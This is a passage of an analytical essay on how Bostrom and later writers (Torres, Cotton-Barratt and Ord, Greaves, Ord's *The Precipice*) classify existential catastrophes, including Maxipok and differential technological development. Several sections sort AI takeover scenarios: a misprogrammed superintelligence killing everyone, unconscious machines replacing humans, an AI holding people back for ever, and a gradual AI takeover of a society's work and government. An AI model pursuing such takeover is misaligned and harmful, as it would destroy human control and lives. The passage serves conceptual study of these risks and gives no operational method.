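Between 2002 and 2020, AI overtook nanotechnology as the higher-ranked risk. The 2002 paper put nanotechnology weapons first among the bangs and superintelligence fourth. In the 2008 poll, they were each given a 5 percent chance of causing extinction. In 2013 Bostrom worried that researchers would neglect the most important risks in favour of convenient ones, and he listed machine superintelligence first and molecular nanotechnology second among the important ones. In 2020 Ord attributed more than half of the total risk to AI, and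 his table had no separate entry for nanotechnology.

Part of the explanation must be that AI advanced greatly while nobody built anything like a self-replicating nanobot. But the tie in the poll came several years before the advances that made AI famous, so the respondents were probably responding more to arguments than to actual progress in AI. They were also different people from Bostrom, and some may always have ranked the two dangers this way.

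### Which technology should come first

Bostrom doubted that governments could stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could kill everyone. He thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive. His policy of "differential technological development" is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come before biological weapons.

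Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He acknowledged its dangers but argued that we will have to face them at some point regardless. If superintelligence comes first, it can advise on policy and advance nanotechnology so quickly that little time passes between the first dangerous nanobots and an adequate defence. If nanotechnology comes first, we have to survive that period without superintelligence's help, and nanotechnology gives us hardly any protection against superintelligence.

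The figures here are illustrative and are not Bostrom's. Suppose nanotechnology has a 10 percent chance of destroying us if we face it without superintelligence, but only 2 percent if a superintelligence helps us. Suppose also that superintelligence itself has a 10 percent chance of destroying us, or 20 percent if we hurry to develop it.

| Order | Survive superintelligence | Survive nanotechnology | Survive both |
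|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology first | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Superintelligence first, equally safe | 90% | 98% | 88% |
| Superintelligence first, but rushed | 80% | 98% | 78% |

Bostrom's advice is right in the second row and wrong in the third. With these figures, hurrying is worthwhile only if it keeps the danger of superintelligence below about 17 percent. He assumed in effect that the danger is the same whenever the machine arrives, but his own entries suggest otherwise. In both the bang and the shriek, people make a mistake about the machine's goals, which should be less likely if they have more time to prepare.

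The other entries on his list are mixed. An early superintelligence built by ordinary programming would probably prevent a takeover by a transcending upload, and a friendly one could also stop the competition that leads to the evolutionary whimper. But a race to build one would favour the owners who cared least about safety or other people's values, and a flawed superintelligence would not help against nanotechnology. Most of the benefits Bostrom expected from an early superintelligence depend on its being good.

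Differential technological development suggests that a better priority is to work out how to give a machine safe goals before building it. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's work on this problem, but he proposed nothing for superintelligence like the programmes he wanted governments to support on asteroids, physics experiments, pandemics, nuclear weapons and nanotechnology.

Some of the people polled in 2008 advised against funding AI and nanotechnology at all, while others wanted crash programmes to ensure that these technologies ended up in the right hands and could help against other catastrophes.

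Bostrom also wanted faster progress in surveillance, because it would make regulations easier to enforce. In his discussion of crunches, he said the same technology could make a misguided world government impossible to overthrow. He conceded that dictators could use it and hoped for two-way transparency, in which citizens can also monitor the agencies watching them. He did not explain how citizens would get this from an unwilling government.

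If regulation failed, Bostrom was prepared to accept force. He imagined that a leading laboratory had built a general-purpose nanotechnology assembler, that plans for deadly nanobots were already on the internet, and that other laboratories would soon catch up. Most countries might agree to strict controls, and he thought the others should first face diplomatic pressure. As a last resort, he argued, a powerful state or coalition should attack any country that refused, even if that country had not used violence, and perhaps compensate its people. He held that developing the technology without adequate regulation would itself count as aggression.

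If Bostrom's assumptions are true, some intervention seems justified. But governments would have to judge whether they are true, probably in a hurry and with bad information. He applied the argument only to nanotechnology, but a government that thought a rival's superintelligence project equally dangerous could use the same reasoning to attack it.

### Maxipok and its arithmetic

Bostrom's rule, which he called Maxipok, was to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning one without existential disaster. He thought people who wanted to help humanity were likely to waste their efforts on "feel-good projects", and that existential risks were particularly easy to neglect because they don't yet make anyone suffer.

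Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, an older rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom argued that maximin gives absurd advice about extinction. A collapse of the vacuum might destroy us tomorrow whatever we do, so every action's worst case includes extinction. The best worst case is then the one that makes our remaining time most pleasant, and maximin implies that "we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow". Maxipok avoids this because it is based on the probability of disaster, which our actions can change.

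In 2013 Bostrom supported the rule with a calculation that starts from the 10¹⁶ lives possible if a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. A reduction in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point is a reduction of 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the two gives

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸,

or 100 million lives. On this reckoning, a change in risk far too small for anyone to measure is worth more than saving a million people for certain.

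He then repeated the calculation with his larger figure of 10⁵² lives, which includes space colonies and minds on computers. Even if this figure has only a 1 percent chance of being right, he wrote, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10²⁰ lives, but his own figures give 10³⁰, which is ten billion times more. The error doesn't change his conclusion, which is perhaps a reason to be uneasy about the argument, since few arguments would hold after an error that large. He acknowledged in a note that how to treat extremely small chances was an unresolved problem.

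Even the smaller calculation assumes that if we avoid disaster now, we will last the full billion years. If each century instead has a 10 percent risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last about ten centuries. At a billion lives per century, that makes 10¹⁰ lives, and the same reduction in risk is worth about a hundred lives. High estimates of the risk can therefore weaken the case for Maxipok, unless the risk is temporary.

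Bostrom expected existential risk to become low once humanity had mature technology, partly because no disaster on one planet could then destroy all of humanity's colonies. But his estimate of 10¹⁶ lives leaves out space colonization, so that reason can't support it.

### Whether futures are either okay or disastrous

Maxipok treats all okay outcomes alike, even if some are much better than others. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepted that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important but denied that this makes existential risk especially important. Many other actions may also affect how well the distant future goes.

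*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, develops this objection more fully. In its main example, terrorists could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would reduce the value of the future by 5 percent.

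Suppose the future is worth 100 without the government and 95 with it, and the government raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.99 to 1. The gain from greater safety is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1, and the loss from a worse future is 1 × (100 − 95) = 5. The government therefore lowers the expected value by 4, but following Maxipok would still mean choosing it because it reduces the risk of catastrophe.

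Bostrom had partly anticipated the problem. In a passage Forethought quotes, he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If so, a permanent loss of 5 percent hardly ever happens, and almost all we can do is make the good category more likely. He thought this plausible because extinction is all or nothing, and because many good enough civilizations might gradually approach the best possible path.

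Forethought replies that a civilization could easily get stuck somewhere in between. An immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid learning it to keep from changing his mind. Different groups might settle different star systems, and if these are easy to defend, the first division of space could last indefinitely. If a third of the settlers used their resources well and the rest wasted them, the future would have about a third of its possible value, and a slightly larger share for the good settlers would make it slightly better.

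Another way to defend the division into two categories is to suppose that value has an upper limit. A hundred billion free and happy people might already come close to that limit, so any future without a disaster would too. But it is much harder to believe that suffering has a limit, since ten times as many people in torment seems much worse. If it has none, futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are.

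The third defence is that the best use of resources might be over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, so any future that missed it would be worth almost nothing. Forethought is agnostic about this. It recommends working on existential risk and also on the terms of any permanent settlement, including the legal rights of digital minds and the rules for dividing up space. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill similarly presents improving the futures in which we survive as a complement to preventing catastrophe.

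Some of this disagreement is about the word "drastically" in Bostrom's definition. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that a great future is a narrow target that even a rich civilization could easily miss. A supporter of Maxipok can agree, call most of the misses shrieks, and conclude that aiming at the target is a way to prevent existential disaster. But nobody would call a loss of 5 percent drastic, so this reply doesn't help with the example of the world government.

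Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a page of his posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a rule of thumb can't be false. It will sometimes give the wrong answer, but it should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than they would with another rule. He also thinks the critics chose an unnecessarily strong version of the two-category division. It may be enough if *most* arrangements that could become permanent and lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future with less than a tenth of its possible value, because those arrangements would then be existential catastrophes themselves.

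This is a good defence of what Bostrom wrote, since he called Maxipok a rule of thumb both times he proposed it. The rule is also practical, because rival governments would probably find it easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values to make permanent. But it is least reliable when a measure would make us safer by permanently concentrating power, and Bostrom's own remedies included a singleton and more surveillance.

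## The 2013 classes that replaced the four categories

By the time he restated Maxipok in 2013, Bostrom had dropped bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. His new paper, published in *Global Policy* that February, sorts existential risks into human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. He had promised an "improved classification scheme" in the abstract of a 41-page draft, *The concept of existential risk* (2011). Before that, *The Future of Humanity* (2009) had divided possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. All of these except posthumanity appear in the 2013 scheme as classes or subclasses.

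### The new wording and the larger grid

In the 2013 definition, a risk is existential if it threatens to bring intelligent life from Earth to a "premature" end, or to destroy, drastically and for good, its potential to develop in "desirable" ways. The 2002 definition did not include the words "premature" and "desirable".

"Premature" means before the civilization has developed nearly everything it could. The qualifier fixes a flaw in the definition of a bang, which, taken literally, also covered the sudden end of a civilization that had already achieved almost everything. If humanity realizes a reasonably large part of its potential and then dies out because the universe has run down, Bostrom calls this an "existential success".

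The word "desirable" excludes losses that nobody should regret. If humanity permanently lost the ability to torture people on a vast scale, that would count as lost potential under the 2002 wording but not under the new one.

Bostrom expanded the grid that locates existential risk among other risks from six cells to fifteen. He renamed "intensity" to "severity", added "imperceptible" as the lowest level, and replaced "terminal" with "crushing" as the highest. He also added two kinds of scope. Trans-generational risks affect humanity for many generations, and pan-generational risks affect all or almost all future generations.

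| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Car is stolen | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one beetle species | Dark age | Ageing |
| Pan-generational | Loss of one original Picasso | Destruction of cultural heritage | X (existential risk) |

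The 2002 paper classed a worldwide Reich that lasted ten years as endurable, because humanity could recover from it. The 2013 grid classes a short-lived global tyranny as crushing, because it ruins the lives of the people under it. It falls short of an existential catastrophe only because later generations escape. This seems a clear improvement, since a horror no longer has to be called endurable just because it is temporary.

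Ageing has the same severity as an existential risk in the grid and is one row narrower in scope, presumably because Bostrom expected a cure. In 2002 he had wondered whether the daily toll of deaths might itself be part of an existential disaster, but under the grid it is not.

In a note, Bostrom suggested that both axes could be extended. A risk of "cosmic" scope would destroy the chance of intelligent life arising anywhere our future could reach, and "hellish" severity would cover conditions much worse than death. The cruel upload whose world was worse than worthless would fit the "hellish" category better than it fitted the shrieks. Bostrom did not explore either extension.

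Bostrom defined crushing harm as death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, and he said that all four of his classes belong in the crushing column. This creates a new problem, because one of his examples of a flawed outcome is a future full of minds that are far less happy than they could have been. Such minds might still be happier than we are, in which case nobody's quality of life has fallen except by comparison with a better future that never happened.

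### Technological maturity as the dividing line

A civilization is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Bostrom presumed that such a civilization could settle space with self-copying probes, redesign human biology, and build sentient superintelligent machines. It only needs to be able to develop and deploy these technologies easily and quickly if it decided to.

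This replaces posthumanity, for which Bostrom had given no threshold in 2002. In *The Future of Humanity* he later defined it as any condition with at least one of several characteristics, involving matters such as population size, life expectancy and control over sensory experience. He admitted that the definition was vague and arbitrary, and asked readers to excuse it because the rest of the paper was equally schematic.

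Posthumanity is defined by distance from people as they are now, whereas maturity is defined by closeness to a limit set by physics and engineering. Two people who disagree about whether anyone should live for a thousand years could still agree about whether a civilization is able to colonize the galaxy. In this sense maturity is the more descriptive criterion, but it isn't precise, because nobody knows where the limit lies and Bostrom didn't say how close to it a civilization must be. A stagnant civilization might easily believe it had reached the limit when it hadn't.

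The new dividing line also changes how some futures are classified. Suppose people master every technology but choose to go on living as ordinary humans. Under the 2002 scheme, it was unclear whether this was a crunch, because they could have become posthuman but never did. Under the 2013 scheme, they are technologically mature, so the only remaining question is whether they are using their technology poorly. Bostrom wrote that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature "may" be an existential catastrophe, not that it is one by definition.

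The 2013 classes treat the people Cremer and Kemp imagined, who live sustainably for a billion years without much new technology, no more favorably than the 2002 categories did, and may treat them less favorably. Permanent stagnation drops the condition that something must thwart humanity's potential, and requires only that humanity survives and never reaches maturity. It therefore applies even if every generation freely declines to develop the technology.

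Technological arrest, the crunch in which the transition to posthumanity proves too difficult, would not be an existential catastrophe under the 2013 classes if the obstacles really were insurmountable. The level at which humanity stopped would be the maximum it could feasibly achieve, so a civilization that reached it would be technologically mature, however modest its achievements.

A difficulty counts as stagnation only if humanity could overcome it in principle but never does. *The Future of Humanity* explains why this is unlikely. If people can manage each step of the work, they will finish it eventually. They would get stuck only if every route, in biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence alike, depended on enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors and that nobody can test in parts.

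### The four classes and their subclasses

| Class | What happens | Subclass | Example or possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | None | A disaster kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Unrecovered collapse | Civilization falls and a resource needed for recovery is gone |
| | | Plateauing | A regime that nobody can overthrow stops progress |
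| | | Recurrent collapse | Civilization keeps falling and rising again |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" | Unconsummated realization | Machines without consciousness replace us |
| | | Ephemeral realization | Competition wears down a good start |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | None | Hostile aliens |

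Recurrent collapse is the only subclass with no counterpart in the 2002 classification, and Bostrom doubted that it could last. According to *The Future of Humanity*, it needs a mechanism that brings down every advanced civilization but never kills everyone. If each cycle had a 1 percent chance of ending the pattern, through extinction or a breakthrough to maturity, the chance of it lasting 500 cycles would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. The pattern could last indefinitely only if the chance of ending it shrank quickly. If that chance started at 1 percent and halved with every cycle, the pattern would have about a 98 percent chance of never ending.

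Bostrom tentatively added that if civilizations commonly go through many cycles with similar populations, it is odd that we are in the first. If there were a hundred such cycles, only one person in a hundred would live in the first. This reasoning resembles the doomsday argument.

In an unconsummated realization, humanity has mature technology but never puts it to good use. Bostrom expected nearly everyone to accept the example of a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers go unused. Another example depends much more on one's ethics. Bostrom wrote in a note that if helping suffering wild animals is an important value, a mature civilization that fails to help them could count as flawed. Few people who worry about human extinction would put a galaxy of contented humans who neglect wild animals in the same class of disaster.

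In an ephemeral realization, the first use of mature technology is good, but the arrangement is bound to degenerate. For example, humanity might split into factions at the moment of maturity and never reunite, having missed its last chance to form a singleton. War between major powers could follow, although Bostrom thought even this would probably end in a treaty or a conquest. His other examples are undesirable competition among machine minds and a wasteful race to colonize space.

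Bostrom explained that a very good beginning counts for little because nearly all the value a newly mature civilization could create lies far in the future. Such a civilization has one planet and perhaps some of its surroundings. Because it can't expand faster than light, it would need billions of years to reach even 1 percent of the resources it could eventually have. It might even do best to save its energy until the universe is colder, when some computations would be more efficient. While it waited, it would do almost nothing, and an observer who didn't know its plans couldn't tell it from an unconsummated realization.

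Bostrom included subsequent ruination "for completeness". He thought people now alive could do nothing about it except avoid the other three classes, and that its probability might be extremely low if a mature civilization starts well. Such a civilization would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover and would have superintelligent advice about the rest. The main danger might come from outside, from aliens or from whoever is running the simulation if we live in one.

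### Which classes need a value judgement

Bostrom stated that the criteria for human extinction and permanent stagnation are purely descriptive, while those for flawed realization and subsequent ruination are normative. In principle, someone with no opinion about the good life could observe that everyone had died, or that civilization had stayed below maturity until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable. But they would need some idea of what a mature civilization should have done to call it dismally flawed.

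Bostrom compared the concept of existential risk with that of democracy. We don't need a moral theory to see that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, but we can't decide whether some countries are democracies without taking a stand on what matters in a political system.

The 2013 division is cleaner than the 2002 one, in which crunches, shrieks and whimpers were all defined in terms of posthumanity. However, it doesn't fit the new definition perfectly. Someone might expect a technologically mature civilization to spread far more suffering than happiness through the galaxy. For that person, permanent stagnation would destroy no potential for *desirable* development, so it wouldn't meet the definition of an existential catastrophe. The list of classes would still count it as one, because it includes stagnation regardless of how anyone values the alternative.

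### Where the 2002 scenarios went

Bostrom published no mapping from the old categories to the new classes. The table below is a reconstruction from the examples in both papers. "Named" means the 2013 paper connects the scenario, or something very close to it, with that class. The other placements are inferences from the definitions.

| 2002 category | Scenario | 2013 class | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
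| Bang | Nanotechnology, nuclear war, disease, asteroid, physics disaster or runaway warming kills everyone | Human extinction | Inferred |
| Bang | Simulation shut down | Human extinction, or subsequent ruination if it happens after maturity | Ruination named |
| Bang | Badly programmed superintelligence | Usually flawed realization (unconsummated) | Inferred |
| Crunch | Resource depletion | Permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse) | Named |
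| Crunch | Misguided world government | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) | Named |
| Crunch | "Dysgenic" pressures | Permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse or plateauing) | Collapse named |
| Crunch | Technological arrest | Permanent stagnation (plateauing), if it is a catastrophe at all | Inferred |
| Shriek | Transcending upload | Flawed realization (unconsummated) | Inferred |
| Shriek | Flawed superintelligence | Flawed realization (unconsummated) | Inferred |
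| Shriek | Repressive global regime | Flawed realization, or permanent stagnation if it prevents maturity | Named |
| Shriek, on one view | Eighty-year delay | None | Named |
| Whimper | Evolutionary competition | Flawed realization (ephemeral) | Named |
| Whimper | Colonization race | Flawed realization (ephemeral) | Named |
| Whimper | Hostile aliens | Subsequent ruination | Named |

Most crunches stay together under a new name, as do most shrieks, but the whimpers are split up. In 2002 evolutionary competition and alien conquest shared a category because both destroy a posthuman civilization slowly. The 2013 classes separate them by whether the civilization was already doomed when it reached maturity. Competition among digital minds falls under flawed realization because the civilization lacks, from the start, any body able to restrain the competition. Alien conquest falls in a different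 class because it is bad luck that befalls a civilization that was not already doomed.

This division is more useful because people can still do something about a flaw in the starting arrangements, but not about hostile aliens a billion years from now. It does mean that two histories could look identical for ten thousand years and belong to different classes. If two civilizations both succumb to ruthless competition, but only one could have prevented it, that one suffered a subsequent ruination and the other an ephemeral realization.

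The 2013 classes also close most of the gaps in the 2002 scheme, which had no category for a slow extinction before posthumanity or for the sudden collapse of a flourishing posthuman civilization. The first now counts as extinction, and the second as an ephemeral realization or a ruination. Bostrom no longer needed to include "something unforeseen" in each category, because the classes divide up outcomes, and any new danger must lead to one of them or to no catastrophe.

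The boundary between human extinction and permanent stagnation is less clear than before. A humanity that stagnated on Earth would die out before reaching maturity, when the planet became uninhabitable if not earlier, so its fate would also meet the definition of human extinction. Bostrom conceded in a note that even his "never-ending" cycle of collapses ends in extinction after a very long time. The difference between the two classes must therefore be how long people last, but he gave no figure. If survivors of a nuclear war died out after three centuries in the stone age, the outcome could belong to either class.

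### The AI scenarios and the meaning of "humanity"

In 2002 it was unclear whether a machine that killed everyone would itself count as surviving intelligent life. The 2013 paper contains an answer, though Bostrom didn't present it as one. He defined "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life rather than as the species *Homo sapiens*, because he saw no reason to think that species boundaries match what we value. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, this might be no loss. In a note, he defined "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture.

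A superintelligence able to take apart the solar system would almost certainly meet this test. Another note says that a civilization of superintelligent machines would already count as technologically mature if it could rapidly invent the relevant technologies. So the sorting of the badly programmed superintelligence goes like this:

1. The machine kills every human being, but it is intelligent and comes from Earth. "Humanity" has survived, so this isn't human extinction.
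2. The machine has capabilities close to the maximum. Humanity has reached technological maturity, so this isn't permanent stagnation.
3. The machine uses its capabilities for something nearly worthless, such as an endless calculation, and nobody is left to correct it. This is a flawed realization, and an unconsummated one because there was never a good period.

Bostrom's own example supports this reading. In his example, machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence, but because of how people built the machines, they have no conscious experience. The future might be very wealthy and capable yet "in a relevant sense uninhabited", because, he wrote, there would arguably be nobody in it who mattered morally. He didn't say whether the biological people died peacefully or the machines killed them, and the class is the same either way.

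Bostrom took the example from his 2004 paper on evolution, where it counted as a whimper because minds lost their consciousness gradually. The 2013 scheme would class that history as an ephemeral realization if a good period came first, though the machines could be identical in the two cases.

Small changes to what the machines are like now move an AI catastrophe between classes.

| What happens | 2013 class (inferred) |
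|---|---|
| Machines kill everyone, reach maturity and have no experiences | Flawed realization (unconsummated) |
| Machines kill everyone, then break down before reaching maturity | Human extinction |
| Robots of human ability kill everyone and never progress | Permanent stagnation |
| A limited AI holds people back for ever | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) |
| A technologically mature AI holds people back for ever | Flawed realization |
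| Machines kill everyone, reach maturity and live very well | Possibly none |

The scheme handles some old difficulties well. Bostrom had called it "questionable" how to classify a superintelligence that held humanity back indefinitely, and the answer now depends only on whether the machine itself is mature. The victorious robots, which fitted no category in 2002, now fit one. It also doesn't matter whether the machine's mathematical problem had a final answer. If the machine finds the proof, switches itself off and rusts, it had already reached maturity, so its end isn't a premature extinction and the outcome is still a flawed realization. The same programming mistake is no longer classed as a bang if people die and a shriek if they don't.

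But this makes "human extinction" a misleading name. Most readers would expect the class to include an AI that kills every human being, but it usually doesn't. The 2013 paper isn't consistent either, since its note on the 2008 poll uses the ordinary meaning, the extinction of "the human species". Anyone who counted the poll's answers on AI as human extinction would include many scenarios that Bostrom's definitions put elsewhere.

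Bostrom's treatment of a later species also fits poorly with his definition of humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. He thought another intelligent species might evolve after we die out, during the billion or so years for which the Earth may stay habitable, though this would be less likely if the catastrophe killed the great apes too. He still counted our disappearance as the extinction of humanity, even though the new species would be humanity by his definition. A gap of, say, fifty million years might distinguish this species from a machine that kills us and takes over the same day, but it would be odd to give the machine a better claim to be our continuation for that reason.

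*The Future of Humanity* used a more natural test. It distinguished a species that transforms itself into something else from one that dies out without any "meaningful replacement or continuation". A calculating machine that destroyed humanity would hardly count as a meaningful continuation. But "meaningful" requires a judgement about value, and in 2013 Bostrom was trying to define extinction without one. Defining humanity by intelligence keeps the class descriptive, but it also counts an intelligent machine that killed us as part of humanity.

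The more serious consequence is that the value judgement comes back later. Under the ordinary meaning of extinction, an observer needs only to count the survivors to know that an AI has caused an existential catastrophe. Under the 2013 scheme, she must also decide whether the machines have experiences, how good those experiences are, and whether anything essential is missing. If the machines are conscious and flourishing, the murder of eight billion people might not be an existential catastrophe, though it would be the worst crime in history. Bostrom didn't draw this conclusion, and he could say that a future founded in this way lacks some crucial ingredient, but that isn't part of his definitions.

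Bostrom's argument from moral uncertainty is a partial remedy, because it lets a situation count as an existential risk if its outcome might be existentially bad. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a machine is conscious, so a machine takeover would qualify. That is enough for deciding what to prevent, but it doesn't change which class the event would belong to once it had happened. Anyone who uses the scheme to talk about AI still has to explain that "human extinction" refers to the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth.

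### What the change gave up

The 2013 classes do not distinguish sudden disasters from gradual ones, the only distinction that the words "bang" and "whimper" convey to most people. That distinction is not needed to judge how much a catastrophe destroys.

Speed matters a great deal for prevention. People can sometimes notice a slow disaster and change course, but slowness also hides it. *The Future of Humanity* describes Jared Diamond's idea of "creeping normalcy", in which a harmful trend moves in steps so small that people accept a result they would have fought if it had arrived all at once. Diamond was writing about how past societies collapsed, but the same could happen if AI systems gradually took over a society's work, wealth and finally its government. A sudden machine coup and a replacement so slow that each generation barely notices it could both end as a flawed realization, but they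 would need entirely different defences.

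## Later definitions of existential catastrophe

Bostrom's 2013 wording leads to an odd classification, or none, in several cases that matter for AI, such as machines killing everyone and then flourishing, a tyranny with a small chance of falling, or a prosperous future with an enormous amount of suffering. Most later definitions were meant to handle cases like these, and none used the four category names from 2002.

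### Good extinctions and bad ones

In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) compared Bostrom's 2002 definition with the everyday idea that an existential risk is a threat to the survival of our species, and found a counterexample to each.

In a counterexample to the everyday idea that human extinction is a catastrophe, natural selection turns us over millions of years into a new species, *Gedanken experimentus*, that is wiser, fitter and more altruistic than we are. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, but it would be strange to call this a catastrophe.

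In the counterexample to Bostrom's definition, the first person to be uploaded is a religious extremist. The upload's copies improve themselves, much as Bostrom's transcending upload did, and keep the extremist's beliefs. They murder every human being, then colonize space. This extinction is bad, but it is not an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's wording, because Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and flourished.

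Torres admitted in a note that the example assumes a transhumanist view of potential, in which growth and technology count as fulfilment. Someone who thinks a galaxy of fanatics is a terrible waste can reply that the uploads did destroy humanity's potential. But Torres complained that no facts could settle a dispute about what "potential" means. An anarcho-primitivist, for example, might say that humanity will fulfil its potential only when it goes back to hunting and gathering.

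Torres therefore redefined an existential risk as a catastrophe that is global, lasts across generations and is terminal, meaning that it causes death or a permanent, drastic fall in quality of life. The victims must be our present population or a future population that we care about. Under this definition, turning into *Gedanken experimentus* is not a catastrophe, because we would be glad to do it, but the extremist uploads do cause one, because they kill people alive now.

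Torres also made Bostrom's grid more consistent by separating space from time. The grid's scope axis runs from one person to the whole globe, then switches to counting generations. A mutation in a person's reproductive cells may affect one person today and many descendants, so it is personal in space but trans-generational in time. Ageing kills people everywhere while the population survives, so Torres classed it as global and terminal but limited to each generation.

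The weak point of the new definition is the phrase "that we care about". Under it, an AI could torment trillions of digital minds without causing an existential catastrophe if people cared nothing about them. Torres added in a note that we should include beings we *would* care about if we knew of them, but this still leaves out beings we know of and don't care about. Torres offered the definition only as a starting point. The definition by lost negentropy, also from Torres, has no such phrase, but it concerns what "us" can no longer do, so whether the case of the extremist uploads counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether they are part of "us".

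### A tyranny with a way out

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) focused on chance rather than on who survives, as Torres did. They imagined a totalitarian regime that uses mass surveillance to control the Earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture and nobody survives. If only extinction counted, the eruption would be the existential catastrophe. They thought most of the damage happened much earlier, when the regime became impossible to overthrow, which is consistent with Bostrom's definition.

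They then changed the example to give humanity a slight chance of escape. The takeover still seems to be an existential catastrophe, because we have the same reasons to prevent it. But if we call it one and people later escape and recover, we have called a loss permanent that wasn't. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential comes in degrees, and they defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". To find the expected value, we multiply the value of each possible future by its probability and add up the results. "Value" means whatever we care about.

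On this definition the takeover is an existential catastrophe even though people might escape. If the regime later closes off the last chance, that is another one, because most of the remaining expected value disappears. If people do escape, expected value shoots up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", using a word that J. R. R. Tolkien coined for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, and the chance of another is "existential hope". (According to Cliffipedia's *Existential hope*, the Cambridge researcher Simon Beard published a monograph on the idea in 2025.)

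The term "eucatastrophe" helps describe technological arrest, a crunch in which becoming posthuman proves too difficult. No single event marks the disaster in such a future, so it is hard to say when it took place. Cotton-Barratt and Ord discussed a similar case, a planet where life might have arisen but didn't. They found it clearer to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

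Seeking eucatastrophes and avoiding catastrophes can be the same goal. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers a development that would make the future much better and whose chance of happening is neither very high nor very low. Its happening would be a eucatastrophe and its failure to happen a catastrophe, so making it more likely both increases hope and reduces risk. If the development is almost certain, its failure to happen would still be a catastrophe, but its happening would add too little to what was already expected to be a eucatastrophe.

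### Potential in *The Precipice*

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) went back to defining existential catastrophe by potential, calling it "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He divided it into three types by the kind of world we get locked into. Extinction leaves a world without humans, unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilization, and unrecoverable dystopia leaves a world where civilization is intact but has "little or no value".

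In Ord's scheme, most of the 2002 bangs are extinctions. Some crunches are unrecoverable collapses, such as a world too poor in resources to rebuild, while others are dystopias, such as a world government that stops all progress. The shrieks are also dystopias, as are most whimpers in the end. Ord's categories don't depend on how quickly a catastrophe happens or on whether anyone becomes posthuman.

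The comparison with a much better future remains, however. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's view that if our potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilization, anything that locks in the current state is an existential catastrophe. His example is an irrevocable decision to give up technological progress. He compared it with parents choosing not to educate their child, who may lose a great deal without suffering at the time. Some of his dystopias are ones people want, such as a world that permanently adopts a single fundamentalist religion, or one where we replace ourselves with machines that turn out to have no feelings.

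Ord dated an existential catastrophe to its point of no return. For example, climate change might not destroy humanity this century, but people's actions this century might make that outcome all but inevitable, in which case the catastrophe would occur this century. The same rule applies to whimpers, so if digital minds begin a competition that nobody can stop, the catastrophe happens then, even if life stays good for another ten thousand years.

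Ord also differed from Bostrom on which machines count as "humanity". Bostrom looked for intelligence. In a passage that appears in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord explained that he focused on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we create. A machine that dismantles the solar system to finish a calculation is intelligent, but it shows no sign of responding to moral reasons, so its survival would not count as humanity's. Torres's extremist uploads are harder to exclude, because they began as a human being.

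Ord described potential as the set of all futures that remain open to us, and deliberately did not define how the set determines the amount of potential. Kritika Maheshwari, reviewing the book in *If Now Isn’t the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, pointed out that this set includes genocides and ages of mass suffering, so extinction would be bad partly because it rules them out. She suggested either counting only the good futures or saying that what matters is fulfilling our *positive* potential. Either change would make the definition depend explicitly on a view of what is good.

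Maheshwari also asked how anyone would know that humanity had fulfilled its potential, or that it hadn't already done so. Defining existential catastrophe in terms of expected value avoids this question, because it doesn't require a concept of completion.

### When the unlikely good future happens

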